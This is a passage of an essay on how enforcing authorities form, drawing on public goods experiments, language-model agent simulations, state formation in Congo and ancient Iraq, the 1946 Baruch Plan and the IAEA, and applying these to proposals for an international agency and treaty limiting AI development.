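Players in these experiments choose an impersonal authority, so nobody has to fear that a rival will get the job. In *Endogenous Authority and Enforcement in Public Goods Games*, Lim and Zhang (2020) instead made people compete to become the authority, a laboratory counterpart to Hobbes's commonwealth by acquisition.

Each player started a round with 50 tokens and could spend some of them on a contest for power. Each token spent bought one lottery ticket, and whoever held the winning ticket became the authority for that round. After the others had decided how much to contribute, the authority could see their contributions and take points from one person. The authority could take up to three points for every token the whole group had spent on the contest, so the losers' spending also added to the winner's power. A conqueror gains in a similar way when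 a defeated leader brings his followers with him.

In groups of four and eight, Lim and Zhang compared 15 rounds without an authority with 15 rounds in which players competed to become the authority. Having an authority raised contributions, and the gain in efficiency was significantly larger in the groups of eight. Tokens that players spent on tickets for the competition could no longer earn anything. The theory predicts that players will spend about 2.7 tokens each in a group of four and 1.7 in a group of eight, but the winners had usually spent much more. Winning also made people keener to compete. Only 12% of winners spent nothing on the next contest, compared with 48% of losers, and a few people held the post repeatedly.

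Larger groups did better in this experiment but worse in Detemple and Kosfeld's. One likely reason is that nobody had to consent to the winner, so one person could not block the authority by refusing. But cooperation was also far more profitable in this game. In a group of eight, players who all contributed everything would earn six times what they would get by keeping their tokens, compared with 2.3 times for a complete organisation in Detemple and Kosfeld's game.

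The contest was a very mild form of conquest. The losers lost some tokens and met different people in the next round. What the winner took disappeared, so he could not live off his subjects as Olson's bandits do. He could still free ride, since nobody could punish him.

A contest may not be necessary if one person is plainly better able to punish. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, varied what it cost different members of a group to punish a cheat. The players tacitly left the job to the strongest member, for whom punishing cost least, even when that person lost money by doing it. Everyone could see who was strongest, which apparently solved the selection problem. Strength also helped with empowerment, because the strongest member was willing to bear a loss that the others avoided. It is much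 less clear whether a powerful state would do the same for an AI agency, because its loss could be far larger than the small sums in the experiment.

In Gross, Méder and colleagues' *Building the Leviathan* (2016), players could strengthen another player by transferring their own power to punish. Cooperation lasted in groups that could do this, but not in groups where everyone kept their own power. Typically, players who cooperated but did not want to punish gave their power to players who were willing to punish for the good of the group. Unlike Hobbes's subjects, who hand over only a right, these players voluntarily handed over the strength itself.

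### The experimenter as hidden enforcer

All these experiments had a sovereign before the first round began, because the experimenters enforced the rules. Kosfeld and colleagues say they wanted to study how institutions form separately from how they are enforced, so they bound members to contribute everything. In the experiments with taxes and funds, fines always fell on the right people, who could not refuse to pay. The winner of Lim and Zhang's contest did not have to worry about whether the others would obey. In the experiment on transferring power, the rules of the game made each transfer effective.

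Kosfeld and colleagues tested whether it mattered that members had no choice about what to contribute. In another 13 groups, members could choose, but faced an effective punishment if they held anything back. These players learned more slowly, but the researchers found no other significant differences. So the results don't depend on taking the decision away from members, though they may still depend on a punishment that never fails.

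The founders in these experiments decide whether to create an enforcer, knowing that it will work if they do. The experiments show whether people want such an enforcer and will help to pay for it, but not whether the arrangement would hold if it depended on the founders. They offer almost no evidence on the compliance problem.

Hilbe and colleagues report that when players have to do the punishing themselves, they usually punish free riders but refuse to punish those who cooperate and leave the punishing to others. In the game in Vienna where players punished directly, they chose to punish in only about one decision in ten. Those few punishers were enough to keep free riding down to 16% in the groups where the strict fund was also available, but they earned less than the people who cooperated without punishing. A new sovereign who relied on volunteers would have to recruit enforcers from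 people like these.

To test the compliance problem directly, an experiment would have to let players back out after creating the punisher. They could vote for a punisher and then each decide whether to hand over the money, carry out an order to fine somebody, and pay the fine. Even then, they would still be in a university, trusting the experimenter to pay them at the end.

The failures are easier to interpret than the successes. Groups of twelve usually chose not to create an organisation that would have worked perfectly and could not have turned against them. Founders who also had to worry about whether the enforcer would work, or whom it would serve, would have more reasons to refuse.

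### Language-model agents

Simulations with language models can run for longer than experiments with students, and can allow theft or violence, which universities would not permit in those experiments. In an early example, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai and colleagues gave language-model agents psychological drives and placed them in a simulated struggle for survival. The agents fought one another at first, but later authorised an absolute sovereign and settled into a peaceful commonwealth, much as Hobbes describes.

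The agents' behavior may resemble Hobbes's account because language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which surely include *Leviathan* and many summaries of it. A model placed in a violent world without a government may simply reproduce that story. Researchers could check this by changing the payoffs so that a sovereign made everyone worse off, and by describing the situation in unfamiliar words. If the agents still chose a sovereign, they would probably be imitating the text.

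*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) used a public goods game in which agents could choose between institutions and pay to reward or punish one another. Some models built up cooperation and sustained it. In others it fluctuated or decayed, and a few followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated poorly, while some conventional models cooperated very well.

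Imitation could also explain part of this. The game comes from a well-known experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, most of the human players at first avoided the community with punishment, then moved there after a few rounds. Models may be repeating training text about such games when they cooperate, or the textbook analysis when they reason their way to free riding. Still, the models differed, so language-model agents do not all respond the same way to the chance to create a punisher. The o1 series dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

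These simulations have the same main limit as the experiments with people, which is that software carries out whatever punishment the rules allow. They are also weak evidence about governments, which do not make decisions the way a language model does. They would be better evidence about a future in which AI agents negotiate or enforce agreements for their owners, provided that those agents were the same ones tested.

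## How real states and international agencies were created

Real states begin without an experimenter to guarantee the rules. Good evidence about how they begin is also scarce, because most early records come from states that already existed. Two recent studies used other evidence, one drawing on the memories of Congolese villagers and the other on archaeological surveys of Iraq. Lasting rule grew out of armed force in the Congolese villages and seems to have grown out of a shared need for water in Iraq.

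### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The Congolese government lost control of much of the country's east in the 1990s, and many armed groups have operated there since. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) asked when such groups stop raiding a place and start ruling it. His ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites, year by year from 1995 to 2013. They spent a week in each village, training local people to compile its history, interviewing six to eight households privately and comparing the results.

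Two price rises that the armed groups had not caused made the test possible. In 2000, manufacturers rushed to buy coltan, an ore that Sony needed for a new games console, and its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold rose steeply after 2006, when investors wanted a safe place for their money. Armed groups can tax coltan more easily than gold because it is harder to hide. A miner produces about 20 kilograms of coltan a day, which somebody has to carry out by road in a sack, but at most a few grams of gold, which he can hide or swallow.

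The groups behaved much as Olson's theory of the stationary bandit predicts. When coltan became valuable, they took control of the mines, taxed the sacks as they left and protected the people working there. They did this mainly near airstrips, where traders could fly the coltan to market. When gold became valuable, they sold work permits at the mines and settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money. There they added poll taxes and market taxes, and some set up courts.

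Doubling the coltan price raised a combined measure of taxation, control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how much places ordinarily differ). Doubling the gold price raised a similar measure in the villages by 0.33 standard deviations. These effects are moderate, and the estimates rely on memories that were sometimes almost twenty years old. Order also came with violence, as the share of coltan municipalities that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000.

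Some of these groups came to closely resemble governments. In 2017, one had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It took a census in each village, audited taxpayers, punished theft and had its own anthem.

Sánchez de la Sierra also asked whether people were better off with a settled ruler than with none, judging by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people who moved in. They were better off under militias, and under army units that ran illegal protection rackets, but not under groups representing foreign interests. So a settled ruler doesn't always benefit the people he taxes, and his attitude towards them seems to matter. A ruler who can no longer tax may be worse still. Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues report in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that when a military operation stopped Congolese rebels from taxing citizens,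 the rebels began to plunder the same citizens.

This is good evidence that conquest can produce something like a state, but most of these conquerors were already armed when they took over a village. The self-defence militias that villagers formed themselves are more interesting for Hobbes's critics, because these villagers did create an enforcer. Such militias account for 18% of the 615 periods of settled rule. Nearly all their members belonged to the village chief's ethnic group, and households considered their rule legitimate in 75% of cases, compared with 17% for the foreign-linked groups. However, the welfare gains under militias came from the larger regional ones, and Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that the village militias were too weak to protect people well, which was also Hobbes's complaint about small alliances.

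### Canals and the first states in Iraq

In *The Economic Origins of Government*, Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023) tried to separate the two explanations. Southern Iraq is too dry to farm without irrigation. In about 2850 BCE, a surge of water from the mountains broke the riverbanks, and stretches of river moved 30 to 40 kilometres, probably within weeks. Farmers who had taken water straight from the river now needed long canals, which several communities would have to dig and maintain together.

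If rulers go where there is most to take, new states should have appeared where the rivers still flowed. If people instead create governments to organise work they cannot manage separately, states should have appeared in places that had lost their river. To test this, Allen and colleagues divided the region into squares five kilometres wide and tracked them over five archaeological periods, from 3900 to 2700 BCE. They compared squares that had lost their river with those whose access to water had not changed.

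When a square lost the river, its chance of belonging to a state rose by 14 percentage points, compared with an average chance of only 6% over the whole period. The increase came entirely from new states, not from the expansion of old ones. The chance of having a canal rose by 12 points, and the chance that the nearest city had a defensive wall by 11. Clay tablets recording tribute became about twice as likely, so people seem to have paid for what the new governments did.

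Before these governments existed, people lived in large kinship groups, or lineages, whose heads settled disputes and organised local work. According to Allen and colleagues, the new ruler, the *lugal*, ranked above the lineage heads but had no enforceable authority over individuals. He depended on the heads to supply labour and tribute, which they could do because their relatives already followed them. This made the empowerment problem much easier, since the ruler didn't have to recruit a police force from strangers.

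The case against conquest is weaker than the case for cooperation. Allen and colleagues reason that when a river moved away, it destroyed the harvests a predatory ruler could have taxed. But a strong ruler might have built the canal himself, for the same reason that Olson's settled bandit pays for a flood bank, and then taxed everyone who needed its water. The city walls suggest people had enemies. The periods also average about 240 years, long enough for one lineage to have subdued the others first. The evidence that heads of lineages carried out the work fits a cooperative founding better, though it can't show that they joined willingly.

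A shared need did not always produce a state, either. The effect appears only where the population was already dense and the landscape made cooperation especially worthwhile. People elsewhere could take up herding and move away.

In both countries, the first enforcers grew out of groups whose members already obeyed somebody. Like the heads of Iraqi lineages, governments negotiating over AI can already tax and command their own people. But the lineages needed one another's help to get water, whereas a government can build a weapon or an AI system without its rivals' help.

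### The plan for an atomic authority

Rival governments came closest to creating an enforcer over themselves in 1946. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen much of the country's wartime science, expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, and an arms race to follow unless an international agreement prevented it. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the following month.

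The State Department formed a committee to decide what to propose there. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the committee. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the plan, and the committee finished its report in March.

Most of the steps towards nuclear power are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge what the government intended to do with the material. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed that an international authority should own or manage the uranium mines and every dangerous plant. Any government found running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If one government seized the plants in its country, the others would be warned and would still have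 plants in theirs. The report relied on this early warning and did not specify a punishment.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Los Alamos National Laboratory attributes the choice to growing tension with the Soviet Union, since Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviets could not build their own, and he trusted Baruch to defend American interests. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto them. Acheson and Lilienthal disagreed with these changes. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

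Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order of the steps:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | An international authority takes control and begins inspections | A treaty bans atomic weapons, and states destroy their stocks within three months |
| Afterwards | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | States work out how to check that everyone is complying |
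| Dangerous plants | The authority owns or manages them | Each government keeps its own |
| Punishment | Nobody can veto it | The Security Council decides, and the veto remains |

The main Western objection to the Soviet plan, found in United Nations records, was that it banned the bomb without any effective way to enforce the ban.

The Soviet position moved a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October, one of the delegation's scientific advisers warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose every kind of verification. The next month Molotov proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. Under this proposal, the Soviet Union could still veto any punishment.

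Baruch meanwhile pressed for a vote before the end of the year, which his allies found too rigid. Time's *Atomic Age* reported in December that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had objected, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported an immediate showdown. Baruch accepted a Canadian compromise, and on 20 December the commission approved his plan in principle. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946) reported that Gromyko withdrew "dramatically" from the discussion.

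On 30 December, the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The *New York Herald Tribune* article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* called this a historic agreement and noted that the report included the ban on vetoing punishments. But the report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, the plan had no real prospect of adoption by early 1947, though the debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

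### Which problem defeated it

The compliance problem was the main obstacle to agreement. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Each government wanted the other to perform first for the reason Hobbes gives in chapter 14 of Leviathan: without a common power to enforce an agreement, the party that performs first has no assurance that the other will follow.

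Smaller steps could have reduced the risk, but not equally for both sides. If the deal had collapsed halfway, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, and the Soviets would have revealed where their mines and factories were. An agreement between a side that is ahead and one that is behind has this problem even when both are sincere.

The selection problem made matters worse. Soviet delegates complained that the authority would be an international trust under American control, because the United States could count on a majority of the votes. The vote of ten to none probably did not reassure them. This conflict was harder to resolve than the choice between Charles and Oliver, because the Soviet government probably preferred no authority to one that its main rival could dominate.

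The negotiators hardly reached the empowerment problem. Baruch wanted punishment to be certain, but an authority without an army could punish a great power only if other great powers were willing to go to war with it. Removing the veto would not have made them willing, and if they were already willing, they could have fought without the Council's permission. The veto therefore mattered less to enforcement than either side implied, though the quarrel over it made the plan easier for the Soviets to reject.

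Historians disagree about whether better diplomacy could have saved the plan. Some blame Baruch's additions, and the Los Alamos account calls his clause on the veto "onerous". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that there were more than enough causes for the failure. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, distrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had lost hope in the idea. If they are right, a more generous speech in June would have changed little.

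The Soviet evidence points the same way. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, long before anybody offered him a plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. But he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", which leaves Stalin's motive unclear. If Stalin would have built a bomb whatever Truman did, he was in a prisoner's dilemma, and no guarantee could have persuaded him to stop. If he built one because he expected Truman to keep his, they may have been in an assurance game in which neither had any reason for confidence in the other. The early start slightly favours the first interpretation, although a cautious ruler might have begun a programme as insurance.

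Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from a single case, and they list several differences between AI and nuclear weapons that would make an agreement on AI harder to keep. Governments can detect a nuclear test from abroad, and they can control uranium without disturbing much other industry. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop being useful to a state. They also argue that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and have less incompatible economic systems, both of which favour an agreement.

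### Russell's proposal to compel agreement

Some people thought in 1946 that the United States should not wait for Soviet consent. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted an international government with sole control of atomic weapons. In an essay that year, he argued that the Western powers should invite the Soviet Union to help form one and, if it refused, apply pressure even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviets to give in. If they did not, he thought war would come eventually, and would do less damage while only one side had the bomb. In the 1950s Russell denied ever supporting a preventive war, but in a 1959 television interview he acknowledged that he had favoured threatening one.

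His proposal combines Hobbes's two routes. The Soviet Union would join under threat, as a defeated enemy submits to a victor, but it would join a common authority rather than an American empire. The threat gives the weaker side a reason to comply, because refusing would be more dangerous than accepting, but it gives the stronger side none. Once the Soviets had submitted, the United States would have had to hand its own bombs to the authority, and nobody could have forced it to. The Soviets had good reason to suspect that the Americans would keep them.

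The American atomic monopoly was also less useful than it sounds. In mid-1946, the United States had fewer than a dozen atomic bombs and was sending most of its soldiers home. It could have destroyed several Soviet cities, but it could not have occupied the country or searched it for hidden laboratories. The Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. American officials didn't know where all the important Soviet sites were, and some saw no hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need fifteen or twenty years to build a bomb.

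The United States might not have used even a more powerful arsenal. A threat works only if the government making it is prepared to carry it out, which would have meant killing enormous numbers of people in a country that had not attacked and had been an ally until the year before. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, when some of his own officials were calling for it. Conscience and the risk of losing Europe were both reasons to reject it, so it is hard to tell how much weight he gave to each.

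### An agency that inspects and a council that punishes

The superpowers eventually created an atomic agency, which several proposals for a joint AI agency take as their model. President Eisenhower suggested it in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Vienna in 1957. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, an online essay that looks for lessons about AI, calls it "much weaker" than the authority proposed in 1946. Governments agreed to it largely because it was weaker. Both superpowers had large arsenals by then, and the agency took away none of their weapons. It offered other countries help with nuclear power in return for being allowed to check that they did not use the help to make bombs.

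The International Atomic Energy Agency avoided the compliance problem by asking very little of the members that could have wrecked it. It also eased the selection problem, because the rules for its governing board in effect guarantee seats to the countries with the most advanced nuclear industries. Its members fund it through compulsory contributions, which are small compared with a defence budget and pay for inspectors and laboratories but no soldiers.

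The agency's inspections expanded greatly after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. In that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the agency check all their nuclear material. Inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, take samples, and install cameras and seals. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, and they choose which civilian sites to open. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared one. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to places a government has not declared, but each country decides whether to sign it.

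If a government breaks the rules, the agency can do little on its own. Its board can withdraw technical help and call on the government to fix the violation, and a conference of all member states can suspend the government's membership privileges. The board also reports the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can order sanctions or the use of force that all UN members must respect, and any of its five permanent members can veto such an order. The UN Charter had already given the Council this task, and neither superpower was likely to join an agency that could order action against itself or its allies. The agency's founders therefore kept inspection but left out the power to order such action, the part of Baruch's plan that had caused the most trouble.

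North Korea tested this arrangement. It joined the treaty in 1985 and in 1992 admitted inspectors, whose samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two more sites, North Korea refused and gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and reactors. The agreement broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal.

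The agency's board reported the matter to the Security Council the following month, but the Council took no action against North Korea for more than three years. It imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, and these did not prevent five more tests by 2017. In 2024, a Russian veto ended the work of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

The inspectors found the discrepancy within months, without an army to back them, and governments knew about the danger more than a decade before the first test. But the response failed, partly because China opposed strong measures in 2003 and could veto them in the Security Council. North Korea could also have shelled Seoul, the South Korean capital, if anyone attacked its reactors, and abolishing the veto would not have removed that threat.

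Still, no other country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the twenty years after North Korea did. Most governments would probably rather go without nuclear weapons if their neighbours do too, which makes this an assurance game, and inspection gives them most of the assurance they need. It could do the same for governments that would slow down their AI projects if they knew others were doing so, but it would not stop a government that wanted to get ahead regardless.

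### Why constitutions hold

A government that obeys its own constitution is keeping rules that nobody above it can enforce. In *Law for Leviathan* (2024), the American legal scholar Daryl Levinson compares constitutional law with international law, which people often doubt is really law because states have no sovereign over them. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, sets out the argument. Levinson points out that both kinds of law have the same two defects. No single authority can settle for good what the rules mean, and the state that has to obey them also controls the police and the army. Yet many governments accept constitutional limits. If so, the lack of an enforcer does not by itself make rules for states impossible, and the first premise of the objection to Hobbes is too strong.

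The next question is why rulers obey constitutions, and whether treaties could have the same support. One reason is that a ruler never acts alone. A president who wants to ignore a court needs officials to carry out the president's orders and soldiers to protect those officials. Each of them has to guess what the others will do, like the soldiers in Kavka's model, who obey as long as they expect their comrades to obey. A written constitution makes it easier for them to refuse together, because it gives them all the same public sign that the president has gone too far. Political parties also have a reason to respect limits on power, since the party in office may need those limits to protect it after the next election.

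Treaties between rivals have much less of this support. A government that cheats on an arms agreement relies on its own officials, who may think cheating is patriotic. Rival governments don't take turns in each other's offices, so neither can expect to benefit later from limits on the other's powers. These treaties rest only on the hope of future cooperation and the fear of retaliation, both of which were present in 1946.

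The reviewer objects that Levinson is still partly Hobbesian, because he assumes that law works only when it controls what people do. In the reviewer's view, authority has effects of its own that we miss if we look only for control. This objection matters less for an AI agency, whose main purpose would be to control what its members build, but authority could still help it. If the agency issued a finding that everyone accepted as official, all the members would learn at the same moment that one of them had cheated, even if the agency could do nothing more about it.

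The American states created an enforcer by agreement. After independence, the thirteen states had a common Congress that could ask them for money but could not tax anyone, and they paid only part of what it asked for. Changing the rules required every state's consent, so Rhode Island was able to block a proposed import duty on its own in 1782. The 1787 Constitution allowed the new government to tax citizens directly and to begin once nine states had ratified it, without waiting for the rest. Rhode Island joined only in 1790, after the Senate had voted to cut off its trade.

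These founders had large advantages over the governments of 1946. They had recently won a war together, none of them was racing to build a decisive weapon, and a state that joined kept its own courts and militia. They left open whether a state could leave, and the country settled this only through a civil war.

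## Proposals and first steps towards a joint AI agency

The United States and China would have to found any effective joint AI agency. Unlike the American states in 1787, they may well think they are racing for a decisive weapon. Each would have to hold back before it could be sure the other would do the same, and neither would want its rival to run the enforcer. People have nevertheless been drafting plans for such an agency since 2023, and in 2026 some companies and governments took small steps towards one.

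### Designs from 2023

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their post, *Governance of superintelligence*, this authority would oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. The post also suggests slowing the race by having governments merge the leading projects into one, or by having everyone agree on how fast AI capability may grow each year. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme first, and individual countries would follow.

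According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea of such an agency. The paper itself expects several overlapping institutions instead. OpenAI's post does not specify who would appoint the inspectors or what would happen if a government turned them away.

Other proposals would replace the competitors with a single developer belonging to many countries. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis published a version in 2023 in which member governments would give a multinational consortium a monopoly by banning all other advanced AI development. Any rival laboratory would then break the rules simply by existing, so inspectors would not have to guess its purpose. But every member would have to close its own projects without knowing whether the others had closed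 theirs. The members would also have to agree on where to keep the computers, because a government that seized one might get a copy of the finished model, which would be much more useful than a half-built weapon.

The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less drastic scheme that covered only civilian AI. An international organisation would certify a country for as long as its own regulator held AI companies to agreed standards. Members would not import goods made with AI in uncertified countries or sell those countries AI chips.

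This design makes compliance easier to secure, because a government that stays out loses trade. It also needs few new enforcers, since governments already have regulators and customs officers. But cutting off a trading partner costs money, so each member would rather leave it to the others. This second-order free riding would be worst when the offender was the United States or China, whose trade the other members could least afford to lose.

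*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, which borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also criticized the shortage of concrete proposals.

### A treaty with two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a much more detailed draft in late 2025. Its researchers think that AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it, and that the result could be human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. People could keep using existing models.

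The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². These limits are strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took about four times the permitted maximum. The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

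Anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing. The American plan of 1946 treated atomic plants the same way.

An Executive Council governs the coalition, and its only members at first are the United States and China. Both must agree to any new decision, and either can veto what the technical staff propose. The head of the technical body can tighten the limits alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Council members fund the coalition's regular budget.

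The two vetoes largely solve the selection problem. The founders don't have to choose between an American and a Chinese sovereign, because neither government can use the coalition against the other. But the coalition also can't do much against either of them. The Council has to approve inspections that members request on suspicion, so each power could apparently block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect both to keep watching each other independently, with satellites and intelligence agencies.

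The coalition would have no police or army of its own. National agencies would look for hidden chips, and members would impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence. If sanctions failed, members could take more forceful steps to disrupt the project.

| Design | Compliance | Selection | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting agency (OpenAI) | Inspections and audits show who is keeping the rules | Left open | Left open, beyond the power to inspect |
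| Single multinational developer | Members close their own projects | Members must agree on who runs it and where | Members supply staff and computers |
| Certified national regulators | Countries without a certificate lose trade | Members must agree on standards | Regulators and customs officers already exist |
| US–China treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Both sides monitor chips and introduce limits in stages | Each power has a veto | Council members pay, and governments do the policing |

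None of these designs gives the agency enough force to compel a great power. Each government's compliance would have to depend mainly on what it expected the others to do.

### How inspection could change the game

Suppose two powers are racing and each scores 2. If both held back, each would score 4. If one raced in secret while the other held back, it would score 6 and the other 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

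Now suppose inspectors might discover the cheating early enough for the honest side to start racing again, after which both score 2. Call the probability of this *d*. Cheating an honest rival is then worth 6(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 6 − 4*d*, which is less than 4 if *d* is above one half. The honest side also loses less, since it can expect 2*d* instead of nothing. If *d* is three-quarters, the scores for one side are:

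| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1.5 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which holding back is the best reply to a rival who holds back. With these scores, each side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other will. A side that cheats loses only because its rival stops holding back, without any authority above the two powers punishing it.

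Several kinds of inspection could raise the chance of discovery:

1. Inspectors count the chips. A few companies produce most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and TSMC in Taiwan, so inspectors can follow new ones from the factory. They have to find those already sold through purchase records, electricity use, intelligence and informants.
2. They compare the chips' capacity with the work the owners declare. A chip can perform only so many operations a second, so unexplained capacity is a warning.
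3. They visit data centres to check whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. At first this would probably require continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking.
4. They report what they find quickly enough for the other side to respond.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the American research organisation RAND, examines several of these methods. In his chapter, Miles Brundage suggests that a country could show how it used most of its computing power and reduce the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level.

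Whether inspections are good enough depends on how many chips inspectors can't account for, not on their share of the total. Sixteen H100s working at half their maximum speed would need about four years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. But if a country had a million such chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 could reach the limit in less than three days, provided they could work together.

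The draft treaty may have a gap even for small clusters. It sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models, but sixteen chips running at half speed could reach that in about five months.

Introducing the agreement in stages would reduce the risk of going first. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2 more to each side than racing, and successful cheating is worth 4 more than racing. If the sides divide the agreement into ten equal steps, a side gains 0.4 by cheating at the first step and 0.2 by complying. If the other side discovers the cheating before the second step and stops, the cheating side loses the 1.8 it would have gained from the remaining nine steps. So cheating at the first step leaves a side worse off, even if inspectors always discover it too late to prevent that step's gain.

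Cheating does benefit a party at the last step, when it has nothing more to lose. If both sides foresee this, they have less reason to trust each other at the ninth step, and cooperation can then fail at every earlier step too. The agreement therefore needs benefits that continue without a known end. In his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, Karl Mueller similarly says that rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour.

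Scher and colleagues also want to proceed gradually, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They admit that the United States would give up its technological lead under their agreement. They think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. As in 1946, steps that look equal on paper would require one side to give up more than the other.

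The example also depends heavily on how much the winner of the race would gain. If racing alone is worth 20 instead of 6, inspectors must discover cheating in time at least eight times out of nine to make it unprofitable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND volume, say that an agreement is possible only if a secret lead would be short and give a limited advantage.

James Fearon's chapter gives some reason to think the advantage would be limited. He argues that even an AI able to do most human intellectual work is unlikely to protect a country from nuclear retaliation. A state that fell behind could still destroy some of its rival's cities, so the leading state could not safely invade it. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that expects the winner to dominate everyone will have a strong motive to cheat, even if Fearon is right.

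### What inspectors would miss

Accounting for existing chips would be very difficult. Scher and colleagues predict that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. Asking owners to declare their chips would not end this suspicion, and software that reports a chip's activity is little help if nobody knows where the chip is. Brundage points out that a country can also run a data centre in another country, so finding a chip doesn't always reveal who controls it.

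Satellites and electricity records can show that a data centre is busy. Brundage thinks these outside signals alone are unlikely to show whether its work is civilian or military, or whether anyone has authorised it. He hopes that special hardware could one day confirm particular facts about a system without exposing the rest, but this needs more research.

Limits on training also become less effective as methods improve. According to the historical estimates that Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. After three years at this rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. A single invention can also greatly reduce the number of operations needed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced it by a factor of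 7.2.

For this reason the draft restricts research as well as computing. It says that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, and that governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a researcher can think about an algorithm without buying chips, and a government could staff a secret project with people it trusted. Inspectors would be much less likely to detect such research than a large data centre.

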